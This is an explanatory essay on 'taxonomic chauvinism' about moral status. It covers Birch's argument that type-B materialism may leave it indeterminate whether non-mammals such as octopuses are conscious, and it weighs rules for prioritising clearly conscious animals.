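# Taxonomic chauvinism about moral status: should beings that share our neural mechanisms get moral priority?

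## The question and the terms it needs

Taxonomic chauvinism about moral status means giving some beings moral priority over others because they share our neural mechanisms. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) used the phrase in this sense in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, a paper on what a common form of materialism implies for birds, fish, octopuses and insects. The subject raises questions in the philosophy of mind about what consciousness is and which beings have it, and in ethics about how much the interests of those beings should count.

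Suppose a vet has one dose of local anaesthetic and two injured animals, a rat and an octopus. Both guard their wounds and would give up food to get away from whatever caused them, and as far as anyone can measure, their aversion is equally strong. Suppose neuroscientists also know that, in each brain, some state carries information about the injury and makes it available for learning, memory and choice. The rat's brain does this through a mechanism of the mammalian cortex that humans share, while the octopus's brain uses a quite different arrangement of neurons. Is that difference a reason to give the dose to the rat?

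Someone who answers yes may doubt that the octopus feels anything, or may accept that it does but still favour the rat because it is more like us. These two positions need different defences, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### Where the phrase comes from

Biologists used the phrase before Birch did. Bonnet, Shine and Lourdais (2002), in *Taxonomic chauvinism*, observed that studies of birds and mammals dominate research in ecology and behaviour, and that scientists who work on less popular animals, such as reptiles and amphibians, often complain of biased referees. Their survey of more than 1,000 recent papers found that studies of ectotherms (vertebrates that take most of their body heat from their surroundings) were framed more conceptually than studies of birds and mammals. This would be expected if researchers who study ectotherms had to work harder to interest a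 journal. The evidence is indirect because the survey did not include papers that referees rejected.

The biological sense is still in use. Stahlschmidt (2011), in *Taxonomic Chauvinism Revisited*, examined 712 articles on parental care from six journals for taxonomic bias, meaning research output out of proportion to how common the organisms are in nature. The more recent *Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern* uses "taxonomic bias" and "taxonomic chauvinism" as synonyms, citing Bonnet and colleagues.

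In philosophy of mind, *Troubles with Functionalism* (Ned Block, 1978) reported that functionalists called physicalism chauvinist, on the grounds that it withholds mental properties from systems that have them. Functionalists hold that a mental state such as pain is a matter of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Physicalists, in Block's usage, identify pain with a particular bodily state. Block turned the charge on functionalists too. He argued that any version of their theory strict enough to avoid attributing minds to mindless things would also exclude some things that have minds.

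Birch cites neither paper, so we can only guess whether he drew on them. He also describes a different kind of chauvinist, who may have studied the octopus closely and may be right about its mind, but still gives its interests less weight than a mammal's. Birch objects that a thinker with another kind of brain, such as a bird capable of ethical reflection, could reason the same way about us. The word "chauvinism" is pejorative, but the definition leaves open whether this priority is wrong.

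### Moral status, interests and consciousness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status when it matters morally, at least to some extent, for its own sake. Smashing a cup may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the cup. Utilitarians take moral status to mean that a being's welfare is included in the total that determines the best action. Others take it to mean that there are reasons to act for the being's sake, and that these reasons can count against the action that the total favors.

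Two cautions from the same entry apply to the rat and the octopus. First, reasons that come from moral status are impartial, meaning they apply to every moral agent, even an intelligent Martian. A parent has such a reason not to kill her child. She has a further reason because the child is hers, but that does not raise the child's status. Second, a stronger reason to save one being need not reflect a higher status. Some philosophers think an adult human loses far more by dying than a rabbit does, and that alone would justify saving the human first. This is why the vet's two animals have an equally strong aversion to the injury, since we could not infer anything about status from the choice if the harm differed.

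An interest is something that others can promote or set back, making things go well or badly for the being that has it. The chapter *Moral Status*, from Cambridge University Press, proposes that only beings with interests have moral status, which would explain why paintings and cars lack it.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. Birch distinguishes this from two other things that are also called consciousness. The first is wakefulness. Patients in a vegetative state and crabs both have cycles of sleep and waking, but nobody thinks this settles how we should treat them. The second is what Block calls access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action. We can grant that a being has some access consciousness and still ask whether it feels anything.

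Philosophers call a state valenced if it represents something as good or bad for the creature, and valence may also occur without experience. Birch cites a study by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues in which larger sums of money motivated people more strongly than smaller ones, even when the sums were shown only subliminally. He thinks the result suggests, but does not prove, that the brain can assign value unconsciously. If it can, an octopus might have an aversion that guides its behaviour without causing it pain.

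### Functions and the mechanisms behind them

A watch is a watch because it keeps time, whether it uses a spring and gears or a battery and a quartz crystal. The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) uses the watch to explain the idea that minds, too, are defined by what they do. Philosophers say that a mechanism "realises" the function it carries out, and that a function is multiply realisable if different mechanisms can realise it.

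The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as a biological example of multiple realisation: humans remember using the hippocampus, and bees using structures called mushroom bodies. This example is less secure than the watch, because sceptics have re-examined supposed cases of multiple realisation and found either that the functions differed slightly or that the mechanisms were fairly similar. In one famous experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The ferrets could still see, but much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex.

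Birch uses F for a functional property, defined by what a state does in a mind, whatever mechanism carries it out. One candidate is entry into a "global workspace", a hub that makes information available to many processes at once. N is the neural realiser, the particular mechanism that carries out F in humans. If the workspace theory is right, N may involve pyramidal neurons (a type of cell common in the cortex) in the prefrontal region and a sudden spread of activity across much of the cortex. Birch allows that all mammals may share N. The octopus in the vet's surgery has F without N. Its own mechanism for F is an N\*, Birch's label for the corresponding mechanism in a bird.

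### The higher priority principle

Birch wants a link between consciousness and ethics that people with very different moral theories can accept, which he calls the higher priority principle. Under this principle, if a being's interests register in conscious experience, for example through experiences that feel good or bad, we should give those interests "higher moral priority" than the interests of a non-conscious being that behaves similarly.

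The comparison is with a being that behaves similarly, which isolates the contribution of experience. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers tests the same thought with philosophical zombies, which are as much like humans as possible but lack consciousness. A runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or one zombie, and Chalmers strongly judges that one should save the human. He still favours the human over five zombies, though a little less firmly. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, he has no clear intuition. He adds that in practice he would kill the chicken, because even a small chance that zombies matter makes killing a planet of them too risky.

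Birch's principle requires only the one-to-one case. The planet case raises questions that the principle leaves open, including whether non-conscious beings can have any moral status. Nicolas Delon, in a commentary in *Animal Sentience*, holds that even an arthropod without feelings could be an agent with goals, and that frustrating those goals would matter morally. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare. Birch need not disagree with either of them, because one party can have "higher priority" whether the other has a lower claim or none.

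The size of the priority is also open. It might be lexical, meaning that no quantity of non-conscious interests could outweigh a conscious one, so the chicken would take priority over any number of zombies. Or it might be a finite weight, which Birch calls a consciousness multiplier. With a multiplier of ten, eleven non-conscious beings would together outweigh one conscious being with the same interest at stake. Birch does not explain why it should matter so much that an interest registers in experience, and he allows that there may be no deeper explanation to find.

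### Why the interests must register in experience

Birch rejects two simpler principles, one giving priority to any conscious being and the other to any being that can feel pleasure and pain. Two imaginary creatures illustrate his reasons.

Chalmers's Vulcan, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, is conscious but has no good or bad feelings. It sees, thinks and acts, and it has projects it judges important, such as advancing science. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour of driving, and wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary human. He supports this judgement by considering people whose joys and pains are extremely faint. If such people matter about as much as anyone else, it is odd that they should lose nearly all their moral status when they lose the last trace of feeling. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with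 a narrow emotional range matter less than more emotional people, which Chalmers finds obviously false.

One objection is that a being without feelings has no real desires, and so has no interests to set back. Chalmers answers that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and think that each can occur without the other. This evidence supports him, but it comes from creatures that have both capacities. Chalmers goes further and accepts that a creature with no capacity for liking at all could want things, because he sees nothing to rule it out.

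The opposite case comes from Andrew Y. Lee's *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* (2018), which imagines two worlds with one creature each. In one world the creature's only experience is of slight brightness, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and in the other the creature is never conscious. Lee finds it hard to see why the world with the experience should be better. He is asking about value and expressly makes no claim about morality, but Birch uses the example to ask about moral priority. Birch thinks that a glimmer of brightness plausibly doesn't give a creature's interests a stronger claim than those of a similar creature without it.

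Birch proposes that a being's claim is stronger when events that promote or thwart its interests register in its experience, which fits both verdicts. The Vulcan is aware that its research is failing, even though the failure does not hurt. What the creature with the glimmer experiences does not depend on what happens to its interests. On this view, pleasure and pain matter so much in animals because an animal that cannot reflect on its goals and endorse them has no other way to register how things are going for it. Birch compares feelings to a currency in which interests are paid out, and adds that reflective beings may also come to value good feelings for their own sake, as some people value money.

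Chalmers is unsure about the verdict on the glimmer and somewhat inclined to grant partial moral status even to a being with such sparse experience. Lee now defends a view that gives bare consciousness a larger role. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025), he argues that phenomenal consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, meaning something that can be better or worse off. He defends this even for conscious subjects whose welfare can never be anything but zero. The dispute makes little difference for the rat and the octopus, because both have an aversion to injury, and if they are conscious of it, their interests count.

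### Three questions about the octopus

Whether the octopus feels its injury is a question for the science of consciousness. Experiments bear on it, including one on how injured pygmy octopuses respond to an anaesthetic. The difficulty is getting from evidence that an animal treats an injury as bad to evidence that it experiences the injury as bad.

There may also be no fact about whether consciousness is the function or the neural mechanism. Block has assumed that there is such a fact but that we cannot know it. The octopus would then be like a coin under a cup, which has landed heads or tails even if nobody ever looks. David Papineau, whose argument Birch adopts, thinks there is no such fact. Philosophers call cases like this indeterminate. A man with thinning hair, for example, may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting the hairs will not help. The indeterminacy Birch has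 in mind has a different source from the bald man's, and it would extend much further, to a great many animals that are not mammals.

Suppose it is a plain fact that the octopus is conscious. The higher priority principle then does not support the claim that its mechanism still matters in itself, because the octopus's interests register in experience just as the rat's do. Favouring the rat for its neurons would require a separate moral premise, perhaps about kinship or the worth of a certain kind of brain.

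Birch's own worry starts instead from a rule that favours animals whose consciousness is beyond doubt over animals for which there is no fact about whether they are conscious. If the favoured animals are the ones with N, Birch says, the rule favours them "simply because they happen to share our own neuronal mechanisms". A defender of the rule could reply that the clear presence of consciousness is what counts, and that the neurons matter only because they make the case clear. The strength of that reply depends on why there would be no fact about whether the octopus is conscious.

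## Why materialism may not settle whether consciousness is a function or its neural mechanism

The argument that there may be no fact about the octopus concerns how humans come to have a concept of consciousness, and what that concept can refer to if consciousness is physical. Papineau (2002), in *Prospects for the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Thinking About Consciousness*, argued that our concepts of conscious states are too vague to pick out specific material states. Birch asks what this would mean for ethics.

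### Type-B materialism and phenomenal concepts

Materialists hold that conscious states are physical, or depend on the physical so closely that an exact physical copy of a person would have to share her experiences. Papineau believes this mainly because physics seems to be causally complete, meaning that physical events have physical causes and need no others. If pain were non-physical, it would then have no effect on the body and would not make anyone pull a hand off a stove. No other property in nature is produced by physical events but has no effects itself.

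The philosopher Frank Jackson argued against materialism with a famous thought experiment. Mary, a neuroscientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. If we can conceive of a zombie, a being physically identical to a human but without experience, then experience also seems to be something beyond the physical facts.

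Some materialists, whom David Chalmers labels type-A, reply that our concept of consciousness is the concept of something functional or physical, so anyone who understood it and knew enough about a brain could work out whether its owner was conscious. Type-B materialists concede that nobody could work this out from the concept, but they say the gap is in how we think, not in the world. *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block 2002) illustrates this with a cramp. A person can think of it as a sudden involuntary contraction of a muscle, or can attend to how it feels and think of it as "this thing in my leg". These are two concepts of the same cramp. On this account, Mary acquires a new concept of a fact she already knew.

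Philosophers call the first-hand concepts phenomenal concepts. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, compares them to quotation marks. We can refer to a word by putting it in quotation marks, and we can refer to an experience by having or imagining it and thinking "that experience". Such a concept contains no description of a brain state or a causal role. This is why the claim that pain is a particular brain state is always informative, and why a type-B materialist can admit that zombies are conceivable while denying that they are possible. Without such a description, the concept also has very little content to determine how it applies to an octopus.

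### Two properties and one concept

Papineau asks how scientists could discover which physical property pain is. They would look for a property that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever people deny it. This method can rule out many candidates, such as neural activity that occurs only in stabbing pains, which is not necessary for pain, and activity common to pain and sensations of heat, which is not sufficient. Some results are surprising. People report no experience of the visual processing that guides their hands, and patients who take morphine for an existing pain may say that they still feel it but that it no longer bothers them.

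However, the method cannot separate properties that always occur together in the people who make the reports. Papineau's main example is a strictly physical property and the more abstract structure it gives rise to. Birch restates the problem using a function, F, and its human mechanism, N. When a woman judges that she is experiencing the blue of the sky but not the digestion of her breakfast, the state she picks out has both F and N.

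Studying a being that has the function without the neural mechanism would not settle the question. Papineau imagines a silicon "doppelganger" with our functional organisation but a different chemistry. If we prick it and ask whether that hurts, it will say yes, because it shares the organisation that makes us say yes. That answer is a true report of pain if pain is the function, but if pain is the neural mechanism, the doppelganger is using the word "pain" for something else. We would already have to know which of the two pain is to interpret its answer.

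The same difficulty would arise with a human patient whose damaged pain mechanisms surgeons had replaced with silicon equivalents. It would even arise between men and women if their brains turned out to carry out the same computations with different arrangements of neurons, since women could no longer simply trust men's reports of pain. Papineau thinks we can trust each other's reports only because we have good evidence that our brains are alike in the relevant respects.

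So far the argument shows only that we could not find out which property consciousness is. Papineau says we can't conclude from this alone that there is nothing to find out. He needs a separate argument about what makes a concept refer to one thing and not another, and Birch develops one by going through the usual answers.

Beliefs often help determine what a concept refers to. We correctly believe that platypuses are egg-laying mammals, and this is probably part of why our concept of a platypus refers to platypuses. But if type-B materialism is true, many of the beliefs about consciousness that people find most natural are false, such as that it is irreducible, inexplicable in physical terms and fully revealed to whoever has it. Our concept of consciousness would have to refer to a physical property despite these beliefs. A few other beliefs would still be true, for example that consciousness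 has effects and that we often remember what we experience, but Birch thinks they are not specific enough to single out one property, since they seem as true of N as of F.

Experts can also settle what a word refers to. A patient with mistaken ideas about arthritis still refers to arthritis when she uses the word, because she defers to doctors about what it is. But we don't learn what consciousness is by deferring to specialists, and textbooks point readers back to their own experience.

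The remaining explanation is that the concept refers to a property because it tracks that property reliably, meaning that we apply the concept to our own states when, and only when, they have the property. But the concept tracks F and N equally reliably, so Papineau and Birch conclude that it does not determinately refer to either.

Papineau borrows a comparison from Block. Suppose an Arctic people has long had a word for whale oil, and a petroleum product that looks and works just like it comes into use. The word applies to the new product if it refers to anything with the right appearance and use, but not if it refers to a substance with a particular chemistry or origin. The speakers never had to choose between these meanings, so their past usage doesn't settle which is right. Someone who knew all about both liquids and still wanted to know whether the new one was really whale oil would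 be asking a question that has no answer.

Many people will feel that we cannot decide whether an octopus hurts in the way we can decide what to call an oil. Papineau acknowledges this feeling and traces it to our habit of thinking about experience as dualists do. We picture pain as an ingredient beyond F and N that an animal either has or lacks, but materialists believe there is no such ingredient. Papineau also denies that the creature's own experience is hazy. The doppelganger feels however it feels, and the only unsettled question is whether its state is similar enough to ours for our words "pain" and "conscious" to apply.

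This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already have strong reasons to be materialists. If someone is more confident that there is a fact about whether the octopus feels pain than that physics is causally complete, they can treat the argument as evidence against type-B materialism.

### Birch's argument about animals

Birch joins this conclusion about reference to the higher priority principle. His argument has three premises:

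1. Consciously felt interests have higher priority, as that principle holds.
2. Many animals that are not mammals, including birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses, have states that represent things as good or bad for them. Whether these animals feel their interests depends on whether those states are conscious.
3. The concept of consciousness is indeterminate between N, which these animals lack, and F, which many of them have.

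It follows that for many non-mammals there is no fact about whether their interests have the higher priority.

The third premise contains empirical claims as well as a philosophical one. Birch thinks non-mammals are unlikely to have N because the evidence ties human consciousness to the neocortex, which evolved after mammals split from other lineages. For F, he cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who would not be surprised to find a similar workspace in all mammals and in many birds and fish. If an animal had neither N nor F, its consciousness would not be indeterminate, because it would not be conscious on either reading of the concept.

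In the vet's surgery, the rat is then a clear case of consciousness and the octopus is not. If Papineau is right, the rat is the clearer case only because it has N as well as F. Our concept tracks both properties because we formed it by attending to our own states. This account challenges the defence that clear consciousness earns priority and that neurons matter only as a sign of it, because having N is part of what makes the rat a clear case.

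### Hidden facts and borderline cases

Block's assumption that there is a fact we cannot know is part of a position he calls phenomenal realism. On this view, there may be facts about which beings are conscious that we could not learn even if we knew all the relevant functional and cognitive facts. If Block is right, a vet who treats the rat because only the rat has N is relying on an assumption that may be false. If consciousness is F, the octopus was in pain and she chose wrongly about which animals were conscious. If Papineau is right, her assumption is neither right nor wrong, because once she knows that the octopus has F and lacks N, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is conscious.

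A much milder kind of indeterminacy is like that of baldness, which has borderline cases. Theories of consciousness use concepts such as "neocortex" and "pyramidal neuron", which describe structures that evolved in tiny steps. While the layers of the neocortex were evolving, some animals probably had brains that were neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. If consciousness depends on those layers, these animals were borderline cases of consciousness. Birch thinks this need not trouble us much in practice. All living mammals clearly have a neocortex, and if a theory made the vast majority of animals borderline, that would be a reason to look for a better theory.

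Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, adds that borderline cases are common in ethics. Someone may be obliged to give $10 a month to charity but not a million, yet there is no exact cent at which the duty stops. If materialism is true, any plausible basis for moral status, whether consciousness, preferences or rationality, will have such borderline cases.

The octopus might clearly have F and clearly lack N, so it is not a borderline case in this sense. Papineau locates the indeterminacy in which kind of property we are talking about, not in where to divide a continuum, so it could cover whole classes of animals.

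### Carruthers's neighbourhoods

Peter Carruthers, another type-B materialist, reaches a similar conclusion through an analogy, which he summarises in the Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*. Someone who is about to move to a new city visits a neighbourhood and exclaims that this is the sort of place to live. She is responding to several things and could not list them all. In Birch's version, a person's judgements about "that sort of neighbourhood" track both low deprivation and low gun ownership, which go together where the person lives. In another country, some neighbourhoods have one without the other. We could find out which of them are "that sort" by taking the person to see them or showing pictures. Even if nobody does this, there may be a fact about what the person would say, and that may be enough to settle the meaning.

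Carruthers thinks that we form the concept of consciousness in the same way, by picking out some of our own experiences and thinking of "this sort" of state. To find out whether a monkey has states of this sort, we would have to give it our own dispositions to judge and see what it judged. But those dispositions belong to a mind that can think about its own perceptions, and a monkey with such a mind would be a very different creature from the one we asked about. Carruthers concludes that there is no fact about whether monkeys are conscious, and he says the same of human infants.

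In the Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), Carruthers raises a separate worry about how finely to specify the function. In humans, information in the global workspace reaches systems for verbal report, reflection and thoughts about one's own thoughts. Other animals have some of these systems in simple forms and lack others. F might be the property of having a workspace of any kind, or of having one with the full human set of systems attached. Both descriptions fit adult humans, so our use of the concept does not determine how similar to ours an animal's workspace has to be, and any boundary we drew would be stipulated rather than discovered. Carruthers also cannot say that animals are conscious to some degree, because he holds that a state is either conscious or not.

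How finely we describe the candidates for what "conscious" refers to also affects which creatures are clear cases. If all mammals share N, the rat is a clear case, as we are. If the fully human workspace is also a candidate, the rat lacks one of the candidates and becomes an unclear case, like the octopus. A sufficiently detailed description of the neural mechanism would have the same effect. Papineau lists cats, along with fish, slugs and plants, among the creatures for which he expects no sharp line. A rule that favoured clear cases might therefore favour all mammals or only humans, depending on how many candidates one admits.

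In *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, Black objects that Carruthers's reasoning about animals would also apply to adult humans, who differ from each other in their mental capacities. If there is no fact about how similar an animal's workspace must be to mine, there is none about how similar yours must be, and I cannot say that you are conscious. Carruthers can use the neighbourhood analogy to answer this for most adults. They can reflect on their own experiences, so he can imagine his dispositions at work in their minds without changing those minds much. He has no such answer for young children and some people with brain damage, and he accepts that there is no fact about whether they are conscious. Black finds this unacceptable because an adequate theory should specify when humans acquire and lose consciousness. Black proposes rejecting the assumption that phenomenal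 concepts have no links to functional ones, so that scientists could define the workspace by capacities that humans and animals share.

### Can successful predictions decide between them?

Birch considers a reply from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks type-B materialists have overlooked that the predictions we make with a concept could settle what it refers to. Shea proposes that a concept refers to whatever explains why those predictions succeed. Suppose the person in the neighbourhood example expects that in "that sort" of place someone will soon pick up the litter. If low deprivation explains why this expectation is usually correct, and low gun ownership does not, "that sort" refers to low deprivation.

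We also use the concept of consciousness to make predictions. If I consciously see something now, I will probably remember seeing it later, but I am very unlikely to form such a memory of something I perceived unconsciously. People who have had conscious experiences of colour can usually imagine colours, while people who have never had such experiences struggle to do so. If F explained why these predictions succeed and N did not, the concept would refer to F.

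Birch answers that both F and N explain them. The cognitive explanation is that information with F is available to the systems for memory and imagination. The neural explanation is that N is connected to the neurons that carry out memory and imagination. These explanations complement each other because N is how human brains carry out F. Deprivation and gun ownership, by contrast, are separate conditions, and one can explain clean streets without the other.

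We can't show that F explains more by appealing to predictions about birds, insects or robots. To count those predictions as successful, we would have to assume that creatures with F but without N are conscious, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

Birch thinks Shea's proposal may work better against Carruthers's worry about detail. The best explanation of the link between experience and memory will probably involve a workspace with only enough structure to produce that link. This would favour a version of the workspace that other animals could share over the fully human one.

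Birch's two answers are in some tension. If superfluous detail counts against the fully human workspace, it might be expected to count against N too, since the kind of neuron involved seems irrelevant to why we remember what we experience. Birch can reply that the comparison holds only between explanations at the same level, and that explaining memory in neural terms requires the neural detail, but that restriction needs its own defence. If it fails, a type-B materialist could justify choosing F over N, and a great many animals whose consciousness seemed indeterminate would turn out to be conscious.

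### Does a functional concept of consciousness help?

Dung would avoid this problem by giving up type-B materialism. If type-A materialists are right that our concept of consciousness is functional, our beliefs about consciousness need not be mistaken, and they can help determine what the concept refers to. His examples include the beliefs that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, that a system that only looks up its responses in a table is not conscious, and that a brain as complex and interconnected as ours is normally enough for consciousness. The concept refers to a functional property if most of our beliefs fit that property, but it may refer to a neural one if they link consciousness to particular neurons.

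The beliefs need not be true of every case. We pick out water as a clear, odourless liquid that freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, but the word refers to H2O, including samples that do not fit the description. Dung adds that ordinary people and philosophers think there is usually a definite fact about whether a being is conscious. He therefore expects an analysis of the concept to identify a property that most beings either clearly have or clearly lack.

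Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, doubts that our concept of consciousness is independent of introspection in the way Dung needs, because the most influential definitions all appeal to the first-person point of view. But he argues that the indeterminacy would remain even if Dung were right about this.

Kammerer imagines that he regularly meets a man he knows as Bob. "Bob" is actually identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves by that name and make sure nobody sees them together. Kammerer thinks of Bob as a single person who is definitely either present or absent. Each twin fits that description, so it doesn't make "Bob" refer to Ernest rather than Elias. Similarly, we may be convinced that consciousness is one determinate property, but if the function F and its neural mechanism N fit our conception equally well, that conviction doesn't determine which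 of them consciousness is.

Dung's functional beliefs do not favour F or N either. A normal human brain has both, so the belief that such a brain is sufficient for consciousness fits both. The belief that a giant look-up table is not conscious also fits both. Other intuitions favour one over the other, but they conflict. Block imagined the population of China organised to carry out the functions of a single mind. Many people find it obvious that this nation would not be conscious, which favours N, but many also find it obvious that someone would stay conscious while silicon parts gradually replaced her neurons, which favours F. Philosophers disagree about how much weight each intuition deserves. Kammerer remarks that if our shared conception were rich enough to decide the matter, there would be far less disagreement about which beings are conscious.

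The twins example is a good answer to the idea that a concept can guarantee its own determinacy. The conflict of intuitions shows only that no shared conception settles the question. An individual with firmly functionalist beliefs might still use "conscious" to refer to F. Two people arguing about the octopus could then both be right, each in their own sense of the word, which would be little help to someone who wants consciousness to guide ethics.

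Birch points out that a functional definition can also be ambiguous. In Block's example, what makes a pill a sleeping pill is, in one sense, that it has some ingredient that causes sleep and, in another, the barbiturate that causes it. A functional concept of consciousness might likewise refer to the role, which the octopus's state could also play, or to N, the mechanism that fills that role in humans. Each meaning would be determinate, but we would still have to choose which one matters for moral priority.

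Dung's case against type-B materialism is partly ethical. He thinks three claims cannot all be true: that type-B materialism is correct, that consciousness matters morally, and that moral status is mostly determinate. He would reject type-B materialism because it seems to him the most contentious of the three. Kammerer would instead give up the claim that consciousness has special moral importance. Birch says that rejecting a theory merely because it leaves us in a bleak position would be wishful thinking, and that at most we have a reason to hope some other theory is true. Dung's argument is therefore only as strong as the case for treating moral convictions as evidence about what consciousness is.

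*Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, a more recent paper by Brown and Papineau, suggests how type-B materialists could limit the problem. Brown and Papineau accept that no one can fix a reference just by pointing. If I show you a shoe and say "that", you cannot tell whether I mean this shoe, this type of shoe, shoes in general or the leather. A concept must therefore include some information about the kind of thing it refers to. They suggest that the concept of consciousness may specify that a cat's control of its actions and sensitivity to its surroundings are enough for it to be conscious. Cats would then be conscious however we made the concept more precise. But Brown and Papineau also allow that the concept may leave open whether shrimps, or even cats, are conscious.

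If the concept did include a condition about the control of action, and the octopus met it, the octopus would be conscious as well. But it is not obvious how a type-B materialist could explain why the concept includes that condition. On the usual account, phenomenal concepts have no built-in connection to functional ones, and this condition seems to be such a connection.

### Dualism and Russellian monism

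Dualists, who hold that consciousness is a non-physical property, don't face the problem in the same form. They accept many of the beliefs about consciousness that type-B materialists have to dismiss as misconceptions, so the concept of consciousness can refer to whatever special property fits those beliefs. On their view, F and N are only physical conditions that accompany this property, and the octopus either has the property or lacks it.

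But dualists have to explain how a non-physical property could affect a body if physics is causally complete, or else accept that our pains never make us do anything. They also have to explain how we could find out which animals have the property. A dualist could learn no more from the doppelganger's reports than Papineau can. Much like a vet who agreed with Block, a dualist vet could be sure that there was a fact about whether the octopus had the property, but have no obvious way to find out.

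Russellian monists hold that physics describes what matter does, not what it is in itself, and that matter's inner nature is conscious or contains the ingredients of consciousness. They too can accept the intuitive belief that consciousness is intrinsic, so on their view the concept has something to refer to. Their best-known difficulty is explaining how the inner natures of countless particles combine into a rat's single point of view. Birch warns that the tie between F and N could return at this stage. If a Russellian monist says that a whole animal's consciousness is whatever our phenomenal concepts track in ourselves, F and N are again equally good candidates.

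## Rules that give priority to the clear cases of consciousness

A vet who accepts Papineau's argument can still favour the rat without believing that mammalian neurons are worth more than other neurons. Since the rat has both F and N and the octopus has only F, she can say that the rat is conscious however we make the word "conscious" precise.

Her position is strongest when the rat and the octopus have the same amount at stake. If consciousness is F, both feel their injuries and she may treat either. If consciousness is N, only the rat feels anything, and she ought to treat the rat. Giving the dose to the rat is therefore the only choice that is permissible on both readings.

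Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes a choice with the same structure. Someone who has promised to bring a bower bird something blue has only a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the spoon would clearly keep the promise, but there is no fact about whether bringing the fork would. Williams thinks that one should surely bring the spoon. We can agree without thinking that blue is a better colour than greenish blue.

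This simple argument fails when the octopus has more at stake. Suppose its injury is twice as bad as the rat's. The vet ought to treat the octopus if consciousness is F and the rat if it is N, so neither choice is right on both readings. To favour the rat, she needs the further claim that an obligation we definitely have takes priority over one we have only on some readings. Birch finds this plausible. He imagines that we can rescue only one of two beings from torture. One is determinately conscious, and there is no fact about whether the other is. He thinks this difference should affect our choice. But both beings face torture, so the example supports helping the clear case only when the stakes are equal. It doesn't settle how much more the other being would have to suffer before we should help it instead.

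### What we ought to do and what we ought to decide

The vet has to do something with the dose even if there is no fact about which animal she ought to treat. *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* (2016) compares this kind of predicament to having to put a borderline red tile in a pile of red tiles or a pile of tiles that are not red, when neither pile is suitable.

Williams uses the example of a promise made at a party. You may have promised to vote for Mary as party president, but you have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In one version, you can't remember exactly what you said. In the other, you remember every word, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so it is indeterminate whether you made a promise. Suppose you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to. This describes what Williams calls your objective obligation, but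 it doesn't help you decide how to vote in either version. You also need to know what you ought to do given your predicament, which Williams calls the "decision ought".

Birch applies this distinction to animals. It may be indeterminate whether we are objectively obliged to give an octopus's interests the higher priority that conscious interests deserve, but a rule could still settle whether to give them that priority in our decisions. Birch calls such rules blocking principles because they stop indeterminacy about moral status from making our decisions indeterminate too. He considers four and finds them all troubling.

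### Birch's four blocking principles

The most permissive principle allows an agent to treat an animal whose consciousness is indeterminate as either conscious or non-conscious, as long as her choices are consistent over time. If the vet decides that having F is enough for a bird to be treated as conscious, she has to treat an invertebrate or a robot with F as conscious too.

Birch adapts this principle from Williams, who holds that we may choose any option that is not determinately wrong. Williams argues that no one can criticise such a choice without taking a side on a question that has no answer. A critic who blames the vet for treating the octopus, for example, has to assume that consciousness is N.

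Consistency matters because an agent who switches between readings can make things worse on both. Suppose the vet can spare a rat 10 units of pain or an octopus 20 on Monday, and a rat 12 units or an octopus 14 on Tuesday. If she helps the rat on Monday and the octopus on Tuesday, she spares rats 10 units and octopuses 14. The opposite choices would have spared rats 12 units and octopuses 20. A vet who keeps to one reading avoids this, since no other choices would be better on that reading. Williams (2014) argues in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* that rational agents have to resolve indeterminacy capriciously, but that each such choice constrains later ones.

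Williams admits that such choices should leave us "queasy". Once the vet has decided that consciousness is N, she must think it would have been wrong to treat the octopus. But she also knows that she could just as easily have decided the opposite, so even if she acted rightly, she did so through an unreliable process. Williams concludes that a moral agent will avoid arbitrary decisions where possible by taking an option that is determinately permissible. He uses this to explain why we should bring the bower bird the spoon, even though his rule also permits the fork.

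Birch thinks "queasiness" is too weak a word. An arbitrary decision about the borderline cases would affect how someone treats birds, reptiles, fish and invertebrates whenever their interests conflict with a mammal's. It would seldom matter if only a few animals were borderline.

A more demanding principle requires us to treat animals whose consciousness is indeterminate the same as clearly conscious ones wherever our actions may cause them suffering. Birch objects that this ignores the moral relevance of determinacy, which the torture example is meant to show. We could answer the objection by giving every animal's interests equal weight but favoring the clearly conscious animal in exact ties. Birch instead considers two principles that give clearly conscious animals a larger advantage.

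Under one such rule, we would treat indeterminate animals as conscious but give absolute priority to determinately conscious animals. The slightest interest of a rat would then outweigh the gravest interests of any number of octopuses. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, defends absolute priority in a different case. He argues that a vet treating an infected dog should not ask how many bacteria would outweigh the dog. He assumes, however, that the bacteria are not sentient. An octopus with F is conscious on one admissible reading, so it is much harder to accept that a thousand injured octopuses should wait while a vet relieves a rat's mild discomfort.

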